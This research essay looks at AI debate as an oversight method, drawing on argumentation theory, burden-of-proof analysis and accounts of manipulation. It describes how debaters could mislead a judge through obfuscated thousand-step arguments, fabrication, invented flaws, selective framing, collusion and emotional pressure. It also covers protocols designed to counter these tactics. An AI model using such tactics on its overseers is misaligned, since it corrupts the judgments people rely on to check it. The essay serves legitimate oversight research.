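An AI debate has a confrontation stage, in which the protocol assigns opposing answers, and an argumentation stage, divided into rounds. It has very little of an opening stage, because the experimenter sets the rules and the debaters agree on no facts in advance. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, however, the verified quotations work as starting points that neither side can deny.

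The concluding stage is missing altogether, because the debaters never decide anything between themselves. The reward also penalises the concession that the concluding rule requires when a defence fails. Under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, a defender who admitted that the patch was unsafe, and so reduced the judge's probability that it was safe from 50% to 5%, would lower its own score from −1 to −4.32.

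Pragma-dialecticians distinguish resolving a dispute from settling it. A court's ruling can settle a dispute without changing either party's mind, and so can a debate judge's verdict. An overseer cares whether the judge changed her mind in the right way, not whether the debaters end up agreeing. It is therefore more useful to treat each debater as defending its answer against the judge's doubts, with the opposing debater asking questions on her behalf. The theory already treats a speech or an article as a similar discussion, with a silent critic whose doubts the author has to anticipate. This works only as far as the opponent asks what the judge would have asked. If she wonders whether the tests cover older machines and neither debater mentions it, nobody has had to defend that point. Letting her ask questions herself, as the judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies did, would bring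 the protocol closer to the theory's model of discussion.

Wanting to win doesn't break the rules. Van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser later extended the theory to cover strategic manoeuvring, in which people try to be both effective and reasonable. A debater may choose its best topic and its best wording, and commits a fallacy only if this leads it to break a rule. Botting (2010), in *A Pragma-Dialectical Default on the Question of Truth*, is stricter. He holds that someone who tries to win by any means is not arguing at all, and neither is someone who appeals to premises they don't believe. A debater assigned the wrong answer will often have to appeal to such premises. But the theory also includes a principle called externalization. *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice*, by van Eemeren and Garssen, explains this as attending to people's public commitments and leaving aside their private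 motives. By that principle, a debater can follow nearly all the rules while defending an answer it does not believe.

### Can a contest be a fair discussion?

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue by their goals. In a persuasion dialogue, people try to resolve a conflict of opinions. In an inquiry they try to establish what is true, in a deliberation they decide what to do, and in a negotiation they bargain over their interests. In an information-seeking dialogue, one person gets knowledge from another who has it, and in an eristic dialogue, people quarrel and each side tries to defeat the other. Walton argued that a move can be fallacious in one type of dialogue and acceptable in another. Suppose the patch's defender offers to stop disputing the memory test if the opponent drops its objection about encryption. That would be a normal move in a negotiation, but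 in this debate the judge would lose two lines of evidence.

An AI debate mixes several of these types. The debaters want to win, as in a quarrel, but have to do so by persuading the judge, and the overseer hopes the exchange will work as an inquiry.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding and are ready to be convinced themselves, from strategic action, in which each tries to succeed by influencing the others. In his ideal discussion, everyone may take part, introduce or question any assertion, and express their own needs, and nobody is under pressure. An AI debate can approximate some of these conditions. But Habermas also required that the participants want only a rational consensus, and a debater whose reward depends on the verdict fails that condition by design.

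The judge can be trying to understand while the debaters are trying to succeed, as jurors do when they listen to opposing lawyers. A contest can satisfy rules about conduct if somebody enforces them, but it cannot satisfy rules about the debaters' attitude. Older codes of debate did not clearly separate these two kinds of rule. ICAR's *Rules*, an encyclopaedia entry from a French research centre, reproduces the "rules for honorable controversy" that Levi Hedge published in 1838, one of which begins, "As truth, and not victory, is the professed object of controversy". In an AI debate, the opponent has a reason to report violations, since it gains whenever the judge trusts the other side less, but that reason disappears if the judge doesn't mind the violation or doesn't understand it.

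### Agreement and truth

Even a perfectly conducted discussion can end in agreement on something false. This is Lumer's main objection to pragma-dialectics in *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation* (2006). He argues that if a discussion aims only at agreement, its result will be true only by chance. He holds that truth matters more than agreement, and that someone who is right may have to accept disagreeing with everyone, as Galileo did. In an example he borrows from Goldman, the quickest way to produce agreement might be to hire a mediator who secretly works out which side gives way more easily and then presses that side. A debater trained on a judge's verdicts is in a similar position, because its reward rises when it finds out where the judge gives way.

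Lumer admits that the ten rules would exclude many such tricks, since they require arguments and valid logic. But he objects that the theory makes even these requirements depend on the parties' agreement. He recommends that discussions aim instead at justified consensus, in which the parties share the conclusion and, ideally, its justification.

Two AI debaters could follow the starting point rule and still agree on something false. This could happen if both were copies of one model and shared a false belief about how a software library frees memory.

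Botting accepts that a single agreement may be worthless but argues that a long series of rule-governed discussions tends towards the truth. He considers gamblers who all believe that tails is due after a run of heads, and so agree by their own rules about the next toss. But they also believe what they see. Suppose they expect tails 80% of the time after a run of heads, and they see tails in 10 of the next 20 such tosses. That result is about 87 times as likely if the true rate is 50% as if it is 80%. Their rule now conflicts with their other commitments, so they have to give it up, and they apply what they learned in later discussions. Botting compares rule-governed discussion with eyesight, which people reasonably trust although they sometimes misperceive things.

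His defence depends on feedback and memory, which AI debate often lacks. The gamblers see how each toss comes out, but the right answer in a debate may never become known. A crash next month might show that a software patch was faulty, but by then the judge would have approved its installation. The gamblers also remember their earlier commitments, while an AI debater usually starts each debate with no memory of previous ones. An overseer could keep records across debates and compare them with later events. Even then, Botting's argument would give the judge much less reason to trust the verdict on this patch than to trust the procedure over many debates.

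### Does arguing responsibly cost persuasiveness?

If following the rules made debaters less persuasive, training would push them to break the rules. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) uses meta-analyses of persuasion experiments to examine how several responsible practices affect persuasiveness. Messages that stated their conclusion were more persuasive than ones that left it implicit (17 studies, a correlation of about 0.10), and specific conclusions were more persuasive than general ones (18 studies, also about 0.10). Naming sources helped a little (13 studies, 0.07), and so did laying out the supporting argument more fully (18 studies, 0.14). Messages that refuted objections were more persuasive than ones that ignored them (42 studies, 0.08).

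On average, these forms of responsible arguing helped persuaders, but the effects were small. A correlation of 0.10 is roughly equivalent to 55% of people accepting a message that states its conclusion and 45% accepting one that doesn't. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) add that reviews have focused on the average size of such effects, although a persuader would also want to know how consistent they are. O'Keefe also found that strong arguments have a larger advantage over weak ones when people examine a message closely, which suggests that giving judges time and reason to read carefully would help the side with better arguments.

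However, messages that mentioned an objection without refuting it were less persuasive than ones that left it out (65 studies, −0.05). A debater who volunteers that one test failed, and has no answer to it, should therefore expect to be somewhat less persuasive than one who doesn't mention it.

*Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (O'Keefe, 2006) describes cases where persuasion and responsibility conflict. People rate an operation more favourably when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. A debater could similarly report that a patch passes 98% of its tests or that it fails 2%, and none of the ten rules clearly forbids choosing the more effective version. The opponent can supply the other figure, but O'Keefe notes that there is little evidence on whether hearing both cancels the effect. He also asks whether advocates must correct an audience's mistake when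 it helps their case. For example, if the judge thinks the test suite is more thorough than it is, the defender benefits by saying nothing.

O'Keefe doesn't claim that dishonest tactics never work, and his averages can't show what happens when a system searches for whatever works best. For the prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained, fabrication was effective against a juror who was hard to persuade. Responsible arguing may therefore be more persuasive than careless arguing but no more persuasive than a well-chosen lie.

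### Do people notice violations?

Rules restrain debaters only if judges care when someone breaks them. Between 1996 and 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Bert Meuffels tested whether ordinary people share the theory's standards. Participants read short invented dialogues and rated the last reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). The researchers tested 24 types of fallacy, covering four of the ten rules: freedom, obligation to defend, argument scheme and concluding. Van Eemeren and Garssen report that the average rating was below the midpoint of 4 for every type but one, and that people generally rated similar replies that broke no rule as reasonable. The project included repeat studies in several countries, among them Germany and Indonesia.

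*The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002) describes in detail six of these studies, with Dutch secondary-school pupils, most aged 17. Each pupil rated 48 dialogues, 36 of which contained a violation. In the study of personal attacks, pupils rated the fallacious replies clearly lower than the legitimate ones, with averages of 3.75 and 5.29, but did not strongly condemn them.

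The exception was the "you too" reply, which answers a criticism by pointing out that the critic has done the same thing. Participants generally found it reasonable, though not in scientific discussions, where its average rating ranged from 3.22 to 3.78 across the six studies. The scientific setting also helped to test whether pupils gave fallacies low ratings only because they were rude. The legitimate replies were rude too, and pupils rated fallacies as less reasonable in scientific discussions than in political ones, although both settings were formal.

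Debate judges may not do as well. The researchers deliberately wrote clear-cut examples, and Garssen, in *Seemingly Unreasonable Ad Hominem Fallacies and Legitimate Personal Attacks*, limits the conclusion to clear cases. A trained debater has an incentive to disguise violations. The pupils also rated other people's conversations, and a judge can find a remark unreasonable and still be influenced by it.

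### Keeping a record of commitments

A dialogue game makes the rules of discussion more precise, closer to those of chess. The philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose book *Fallacies* (1970) revived study of the subject, proposed that each speaker should have a public record of the statements they have made or conceded. These statements are the speaker's commitments, which they must defend or withdraw but need not believe.

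*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes Henry Prakken's system for persuasion dialogues, which has six kinds of move. A speaker can claim something, ask why, give reasons (a "since" move), ask for the other side's view (a "question" move), concede or retract. The rules list the usual replies to each move. For example, when asked why they believe a claim, a speaker can give reasons for it or retract it. Claiming and giving reasons add statements to the speaker's record, conceding adds the other side's statement, and retracting removes one. In the paper's version, the game ends when a speaker concedes the other side's original claim or retracts their own.

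Suppose the two debaters play this game about the patch, with the added rule that a debater whose record becomes inconsistent must withdraw something from it before continuing. Four statements matter here.

- S: the patch is safe.
- A: every test in the suite passed on every machine.
- K: the suite includes the memory test.
- F: the memory test failed on older machines.

| Move | Defender's record afterwards |
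|---|---|
| 1. The defender claims S | S |
| 2. The opponent asks why S | S |
| 3. The defender gives A and K as reasons for S | S, A, K |
| 4. The opponent asks why A | S, A, K |
| 5. The defender plays down the one exception, F, on the grounds that few people use older machines | S, A, K, F: inconsistent |
| 6. The defender retracts A | S, K, F |

A and K imply that the memory test passed on every machine, which contradicts F. A program can derive this contradiction without being given any facts about software. The defender is still committed to S but has lost its main reason for it, so the opponent can ask again why the patch is safe. If the defender has no other reason, it has to retract S and loses.

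The check works only on what is in the record. Without K, the program would have missed the contradiction, because it would have had no information that the memory test belonged to the suite. It would also have found nothing if the defender had withheld F or lied consistently. As Botting points out, consistency is necessary for a set of statements to be true, but not sufficient.

In Botting's account, persuading someone means showing that their commitments become inconsistent unless they accept the conclusion. A judge who only reads and then states a probability has made no commitments for the debaters to work from. Asking her after each round which premises she accepts would create a record of her commitments and show the overseer if her final probability had little to do with them.

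### Language models in dialogue games

Robinson and colleagues built PERSUASIO, a platform that runs Prakken's game in ordinary language. They staged 192 debates on British government policy among 13 computer science students and nine AI debaters (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three configurations). They ranked the debaters twice, once by who won under the rules and once by how persuasive 3,234 other people found short excerpts.

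The two rankings differed considerably. All nine AI debaters ranked above every student on perceived persuasiveness. In the ranking based on the rules, a student came first, and students took five of the top ten places. The two AI debaters that readers found most persuasive came only 13th and 14th.

This fits the worry that persuasive text need not be well argued, but the formal ranking is a doubtful measure of good argument. A debater lost only by conceding or by retracting its original claim, and each AI debater judged for itself whether it had done so. Debates that ran out of time or turns counted as draws, so a debater could avoid losing by never conceding or retracting. The models' instructions also ranked these as the least persuasive moves. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how readily they concede, and suggest comparing these results with those of a neutral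 adjudicator. They did not test whether the difference between the rankings could be due to chance.

The language models that kept the record often made mistakes. They had to label each sentence as one of the six moves and decide whether a new statement repeated an old one. In a test on 60 sentences, they labelled about two thirds correctly. At that rate, a model would label all six moves in the patch exchange correctly less than 10% of the time, if errors were independent. Many of the errors confused "why" with "question", which does little harm because neither adds to the record. Newer models would probably do better. An overseer could also require debaters to label their own moves, but it would then have to check that the labels fitted the text.

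Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, used a game to study replies to personal attacks. They had five language models reply to attacks on a candidate's character in 97 exchanges from US presidential debates. The candidates themselves rebutted the accusation with evidence in 59% of cases and often attacked the accuser in return, while most of the models kept to logical defences. Gajewska and colleagues attribute this to safety training and see it as a weakness in political debate, but it is an advantage in a debate that is supposed to inform a judge.

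Gajewska and colleagues' game gives each speaker a credibility of 1 or 0 and multiplies it by the logical standing of the speaker's argument, also 1 or 0. A successful attack on a speaker's character therefore reduces the value of all their arguments to 0. Gajewska and colleagues contrast this with Hamblin's games, which treat a speaker only as someone who makes moves. Hamblin's approach seems safer for AI debate wherever the judge can check a claim herself.

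### Which rules a program can check

The ten rules differ greatly in what it takes to check them.

| What the check needs | Rules | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Freedom, obligation to defend, starting point, validity | Whether both sides had their turns, whether each challenge got a reply, whether a "shared" fact is on the agreed list, whether a formal proof is valid |
| Interpretation by a person or model | Standpoint, relevance, unexpressed premise, argument scheme, concluding, and the demand for clear language | What a speaker meant, and how well the reasons support the conclusion |
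| Knowledge of intent | The ban on deliberate misreading | Whether a debater misread its opponent on purpose |

A program can check only part of each rule in the top row. It can find a challenge that got no reply, but it can't tell an answer from an evasion, or a threat from a fair warning. Checking the starting point rule requires a list of agreed facts, which debates rarely have. The validity rule covers only reasoning that a debater spells out in full, and most arguments about a patch leave something unstated. A debater rewarded for passing these checks could learn to reply to every challenge without answering most of them.

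The standpoint rule is one of the easier rules to check among those that need interpretation, since a reader can compare an attack with what the other side wrote. The concluding rule is the hardest, because it depends on whether the reasons given are sufficient. The overseer can leave that decision to the judge, but then can't use the rule to check her.

The theory concentrates on public commitments, so only its ban on deliberate misreading depends on intent. An overseer could avoid having to judge intent by penalizing every misreading. Honest debaters would then sometimes lose marks for misunderstanding an opponent, but they would also have a reason to quote opponents accurately.

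## Burden of proof and what an unrefuted argument shows

A judge who reads a thousand-step proof that the patch is safe has not checked the steps herself. If her confidence rises from 50% to 80%, it is because the opponent had a chance to find an error and reported none. Whether that is a good reason depends partly on what each debater had to show.

A burden of proof is a duty to support a claim, with a rule for who loses if the support is missing. A presumption, such as a defendant's innocence, is a claim that people may take for granted until someone gives a reason against it, so the burden falls on whoever denies it. Prakken and Sartor's *A logical analysis of burdens of proof* distinguishes three burdens in law. The side with the burden of persuasion loses an issue if the evidence is balanced. The side with the burden of production must offer enough evidence for the issue to be worth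 considering. The tactical burden falls on whoever would lose if the argument stopped now, so it can change sides with every speech.

Under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, neither debater has a burden of persuasion, because a judge who ends at 50% gives both of them the same score. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) defends the use of burdens outside law against Hahn and Oaksford, who doubt that the legal idea applies there. A court has to reach a practical decision, while people in a discussion often only want to become more or less confident, which requires no threshold. In AI debate, the judge can report a probability without a threshold, but the overseer who acts on it needs one. If an unsafe patch would do nine times as much harm as a safe one would do good, the overseer should install the patch only when its probability of being safe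 is above 90%. At 80%, the overseer should not install it, even if the opponent refuted nothing.

Ralph Johnson, who co-wrote the textbook that introduced the acceptability, relevance and sufficiency tests, argues in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002) that arguers must anticipate objections and deal with alternative positions, as well as give good premises. Critics reply that this demands too much. Govier examined the proposal in *Arguing Forever?* (1998), and the philosopher Scott Aikin credits her with the objection that it leads to a regress, presumably because each answer to an objection is a further argument, and objections to that argument must be answered too. Aikin defends the duty on the grounds that an unanswered objection can defeat a hearer's justification for believing a conclusion, so an argument meant to justify belief has to deal with it.

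Debate divides this work between an opponent, who raises objections, and a defender, who answers them. It also ends the regress by stopping the exchange after a set number of rounds. The judge then has to decide how to treat the objections that nobody raised.

### What silence is worth

A judge who accepts the proof because nobody refuted it is reasoning roughly like this:

1. If the proof had a flaw, a debater could find it.
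2. The opponent was able to find it and wanted to report it.
3. The opponent could have made the judge see it.
4. The opponent showed her no flaw.
5. So the proof is probably sound.

Let d be the chance that the opponent would have shown her a flaw if there were one. Suppose she starts by giving the proof an even chance of being sound, and the opponent never convinces her of a flaw in a sound proof. After hearing no successful objection, her probability that the proof is sound should be

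1 / (2 − d).

To reach 80% confidence, the judge needs d to be 75%. Suppose a flaw has a 90% chance of being findable, the opponent has a 90% chance of finding and reporting it if it is, and the judge has a 90% chance of understanding the report. Then d is the product of the three, 73%, and her confidence should stop at 79%. If any one of the three chances is very low, the lack of a refutation is almost no evidence that the argument is sound.

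Some arguments have flaws that are hard to find, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. The opponent may also miss a flaw because it is a weaker system than the defender, or a copy that misses the same things. The zero-sum reward gives the opponent a reason to report any flaw it finds, unless the two debaters have learned to collude, but under a word limit it may use its space for a different objection.

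Even an opponent who finds the flaw may be unable to show it to the judge. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. For example, an opponent might recognize from long experience that memory-handling code in this style tends to fail, but have no argument that the judge could check.

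It is also not always clear whether the opponent has shown a flaw. The judge may overlook a good objection, or accept a bad reply to it because the opponent had no turn left. Even a sound proof establishes its conclusion only for the cases it covers. If the proof is based on the assumption that the patch will run on new machines, the opponent's silence about the proof gives the judge little evidence about old ones.

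### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in the debate game. They treat whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it is true, they hope the best strategy for both debaters will be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

A false claim can be easy to refute, as in a debate about how many primes there are below a million. Suppose Alice gives a false total. She must also give a total for each half of the range, and at least one of these must be false too. Bob picks a half with a false total, Alice divides it again, and after about twenty divisions she is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check.

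The judge needs to read very little in such a game. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other points to one step that it says is wrong. The judge reads the pointer, the claimed result of that step and its two inputs, which take at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation with s steps, or about 13 bits for a thousand steps and 23 for a million. Each step is a logical operation, much smaller than a step of a proof in English. The judge can ignore everything else because the debaters in this model have unlimited computing power, so an opponent that wants to find an error will find one if it exists.

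Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two agents revealed a few pixels to a classifier, each trying to make it recognize a different digit. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them, so the experiment is evidence about misleading selection more than about lies.

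Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied the claim mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. In their model, the debaters know every fact, each may reveal N of them, and the judge updates her beliefs on the facts they reveal. The correct answer wins if it depends on no more than N facts, because the honest debater can reveal them all. If it depends on even one more, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

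They describe three ways this can happen. A question can be unfair, meaning that the true answer requires more to be shown than the false one. Suppose the patch is safe only if ten conditions hold, all equally likely and independent, and the judge initially gives it a 50% chance of being safe. All ten hold, but the honest defender has time to show only five. The judge ends up 71% confident that the patch is safe, and the opponent has kept her confidence that low by talking about other things. A debate can also be unstable, with each new fact reversing the verdict, so that whoever speaks last wins. Finally, a debater can stall by raising objections that take longer to answer than to raise.

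The judge in this model treats the revealed facts as a random sample, so she learns nothing from what the opponent leaves out. A shrewder judge would notice that the opponent could see all ten conditions and needed only one failure to win. Since it showed none, she could conclude that all ten hold. This inference lets the honest defender win when the opponent really does know whether each condition holds.

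Kovařík and Carey also suggest that an overseer can check a debate by repeating it with the speaking order reversed. If the order makes a large difference to the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well. But a debate can still be wrong when order makes no difference. For example, when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, their strengths add up the same way in any order, but the verdict is still off by the difference in total strength between the evidence each side left out.

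### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an obfuscated argument, one that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where.

Suppose the patch is unsafe and the defender has to argue that it is safe. The defender picks some statement A that both debaters consider about 50% likely, perhaps a technical claim about how the compiler orders memory operations. It then asserts that A is true and that if A is true, the patch is safe. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second counts as true, because logicians treat an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. If A is true, the second is false, because the patch is unsafe. The defender can split each assertion in the same way, using a new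 uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

If the proof has 1,000 steps and one is flawed, an opponent with time to examine 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. By the formula above, a judge who gives the proof a 50% chance of being correct should raise that to only 50.5% if the opponent finds no flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, likewise concludes that the opponent can do no better than guess at random. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can use such arguments to force a draw in older protocols, where a debater loses if it can't identify a flaw.

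Such arguments would be easy to reject if honest ones looked different, as they do in Barnes and Christiano's first example. Both debaters can quickly test whether a huge number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. If the number is not prime, the honest side can present the test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest side says that there is no factor below some point and none above it, and keeps dividing the range. This resembles the prime-counting game, except that Bob no longer knows which half contains the lie. The dishonest side can reply that the proof of the test must also contain a mistake, though it can't say where. Here, the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in a short proof would be easy to find and a factor would not, so failing to find a mistake supports the proof, but failing to find a factor doesn't support the claim that the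 number is prime.

In the physics debates, honest arguments were long and fragile too. One example had about 30 statements when only partly worked out. On the final statement they disagreed about most, one debater gave a probability of roughly 100% and the other 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano doubt that judges can be that precise. They conclude that people can trust an unrefuted argument only if it is short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws.

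### Making the defender answer for fragile arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shifts the burden of proof by no longer requiring the opponent to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and divides the claim behind it into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, states a probability for the answer and then for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. The prover picks a sub-claim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and then divides that sub-claim in turn. The process repeats until the judge can decide a sub-claim directly.

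The prover gains in proportion to the size of the estimator's error when it correctly identifies the direction of that error, and loses when it gets the direction wrong. In the last round, the judge's decision reveals the error. In earlier rounds, an error is a mismatch between the estimator's probability for a claim and the probability implied by its estimates for the claim's parts. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger the more the estimator agrees with the prover's answer.

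Suppose a dishonest prover divides the claim that the patch is safe into ten parts, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten again. One of the thousand final steps is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can assign the claim a probability of zero and still give each of the first ten parts a 90% chance of being true, because it also estimates that exactly one of them is false. It gives each part at the next level 99% and each final step 99.9%. The prover will almost certainly lead the judge to a true step, where the estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover gets almost no reward even though nobody has found the false step.

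A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against an honest prover. If a true conclusion needs all ten parts, the estimator can deny it outright while being only ten percentage points wrong about each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. A division into parts is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. When a conclusion needs all ten parts, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that two thirds of published studies support a claim and a simple majority would be enough. Overturning the claim would mean discrediting a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4.

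They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument, who knows the correct answer to every sub-claim, can secure a minimum expected reward whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any prover, honest or not, some estimator can hold the prover's average reward down to roughly what its share of correct answers deserves. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that doesn't depend on how hard the sub-claims are but includes 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of parts a claim is divided into. For ten parts, 2 to the power of 3q is about a billion, so the result is useful only when claims are divided into a few parts. Together, the two results mean that if training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly.

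Training may not reach it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried the protocol with models of one billion parameters and did not get truthful reasoning. The guarantee also concerns averages over many questions, so it doesn't show that any particular verdict is right. The main theorem originally contained an error, which three later co-authors found and repaired by redefining stability.

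The proof also leaves open how many important questions have stable arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, says that stable arguments exist where enough independent evidence supports the truth, but a judge may struggle to tell whether evidence is independent. Barnes replied there that the protocol does not solve her original examples. Her problem was how to tell honest but fragile arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol rejects both. Rejecting both is a cautious default for a patch, but it also rejects true claims that have only fragile arguments. In the same discussion, Irving added that the estimator must know roughly what the prover knows, and that systematic errors by human judges could undermine the result.

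*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, makes the burden of proof explicit. The defender divides its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The opponent can then object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, and if the objection is correct, the defender loses at once. Otherwise, the debate continues on a sub-claim that the opponent picks at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument, so the opponent never has to know which sub-claim is false.

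For example, the defender might say that two thirds of the papers in a field support its claim, when in truth a majority do not. At least a quarter of the papers it cites must then not support the claim, so checking one at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie. If it had cited only 50 papers out of 99, a single error could change the result, and the opponent could object that the argument is too sensitive. With three levels of two-thirds majorities, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and about 190 runs have a 95% chance. Checking all 99 papers at each level would take about 970,000 decisions.

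This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the other side does. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judges and cannot examine how they reach their answers. A proof that needs all of its thousand steps has a sensitivity of 1,000, so its defender must find a less sensitive argument or lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could treat mathematics separately and require proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

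### Objections to flaws that do not exist

Putting the whole burden on the defender creates the opposite problem, because a critic that need not prove its objections can win by inventing them. Irving and colleagues noted that a claimed flaw can itself be flawed, and that someone must then point this out to the judge. Inventing flaws is also an effective way to stall, because a claim such as "The patch mishandles memory when two users log in at once" takes one sentence to write and perhaps an hour to disprove.

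People can filter out some invented flaws. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that people working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than the model did alone and caught a similar number of real ones. Elasky and colleagues measured a drop in checking, which suggests that AI judges may be less careful.

Rewards can encourage a critic to invent errors. The critic that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained would receive 0.25 more reward if an invented error turned two of the judge's eight votes against a correct solution.

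When a critic objects too readily, the absence of a convincing objection is also weaker evidence that a proof is sound. Suppose the critic convinces the judge of a flaw in 75% of flawed proofs but also in 50% of sound ones. If the judge initially thinks a proof is 50% likely to be flawed, a convincing objection should raise that probability only to 60%. If she hears no convincing objection, her probability that the proof is sound should rise to 67%, instead of the 80% it would reach if the critic never misled her.

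One remedy is to check the critic's objections. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* cites DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model for mathematical reasoning, whose developers had one model criticize a proof and another criticize the criticism. An overseer could also set the critic's burden of proof by penalizing false alarms. Suppose a critic gains one point if a check confirms the flaw and loses c points if it does not. Objecting then raises the critic's expected score only if it is more than c / (1 + c) confident that the check will confirm the flaw, which is 80% if c is 4.

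But a penalty that discourages invention can also stop an honest critic from objecting to an obfuscated argument. The critic may be certain that the thousand-step proof is wrong, yet give each step only a 0.1% chance of being the false one, so it would never name a step. If the overseer lets it say "there is a flaw somewhere", a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound proof, and checking a few steps won't show which critic is right.

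An objection to an argument's sensitivity avoids this, since someone can check it without finding a flaw. The check requires an agreed rule for how the sub-claims determine the conclusion, such as a majority of papers. In a debate about the patch, the two sides may lack such a rule because they disagree about whether passing nine tests out of ten is strong evidence of safety or only the tenth test matters.

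## Manipulation: bypassed reason, trickery and pressure

A debater can meet its burden of proof, keep to the rules of discussion and still influence the judge in a way that most people would object to and probably call manipulation. Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, which leaves people no reasonable alternative, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts by whether they define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

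Two speeches about the patch show the differences. In the technical padding speech, the defender has nothing to add to the test results the judge has already seen. It writes six paragraphs about allocators and memory barriers that have no bearing on whether the patch is safe, and the judge's confidence rises from 50% to 80%.

In the other speech, the opponent gives a vivid warning about a real risk. The judge already knows that the memory test failed on older machines and that hospitals run the program on them. Suppose these facts justify lowering her confidence from 50% to 20%, but she read them carelessly and lowered it only to 40%. The opponent then describes a nurse on a night ward whose screen freezes while she is checking a dose. The description contains no new evidence, but it lowers the judge's confidence to 20%.

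### Bypassing reason

The simplest account defines manipulation as influencing people without engaging their ability to reason. The best example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message that viewers don't notice makes them want a particular drink. Taken literally, the account covers hardly anything else. It excludes nagging and flattery, for example, because someone who nags or flatters relies on the other person to think about it and give in.

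A looser version, which counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, covers too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic warnings about smoking, which may tell smokers nothing new but are not obviously manipulative. Dressing up for an interview is also a non-rational influence, since it is very poor evidence of what the candidate is like on other days. Emotions can be reasonable, so one could count some emotional appeals as rational persuasion, but then the account no longer explains which appeals are manipulative.

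*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) examines a more careful version, on which manipulation bypasses or subverts people's ability to revise their beliefs, weigh their options and act on the result. In one of Gorin's cases, which fits this version well, a doctor wants a 90-year-old patient to give up her demand for a scarce treatment. He knows that 90% of patients survive it, but tells her that 10% do not, because he expects this wording to put her off. She declines the treatment. His statement is true, but it exploits a bias and so keeps her from the decision that her own values support.

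Gorin then describes manipulation that doesn't interfere with anyone's reasoning. A man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. To win her trust, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. She had good reason for everything she came to believe. If she later read about the plan in his journal, she could still reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her. A debater could do something similar by quoting accurately for two rounds so that the judge believes a false claim in the third.

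### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that works by exploiting weak points in how someone makes decisions. An influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. By this definition, a cafeteria manager who places salad at eye level so that people will take more of it is plausibly manipulating them, though perhaps for a good enough reason.

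The account has trouble with open nagging and peer pressure. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day hides neither the method nor the aim. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed. That may explain some guilt trips, but Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips can all work on people who know exactly what is happening.

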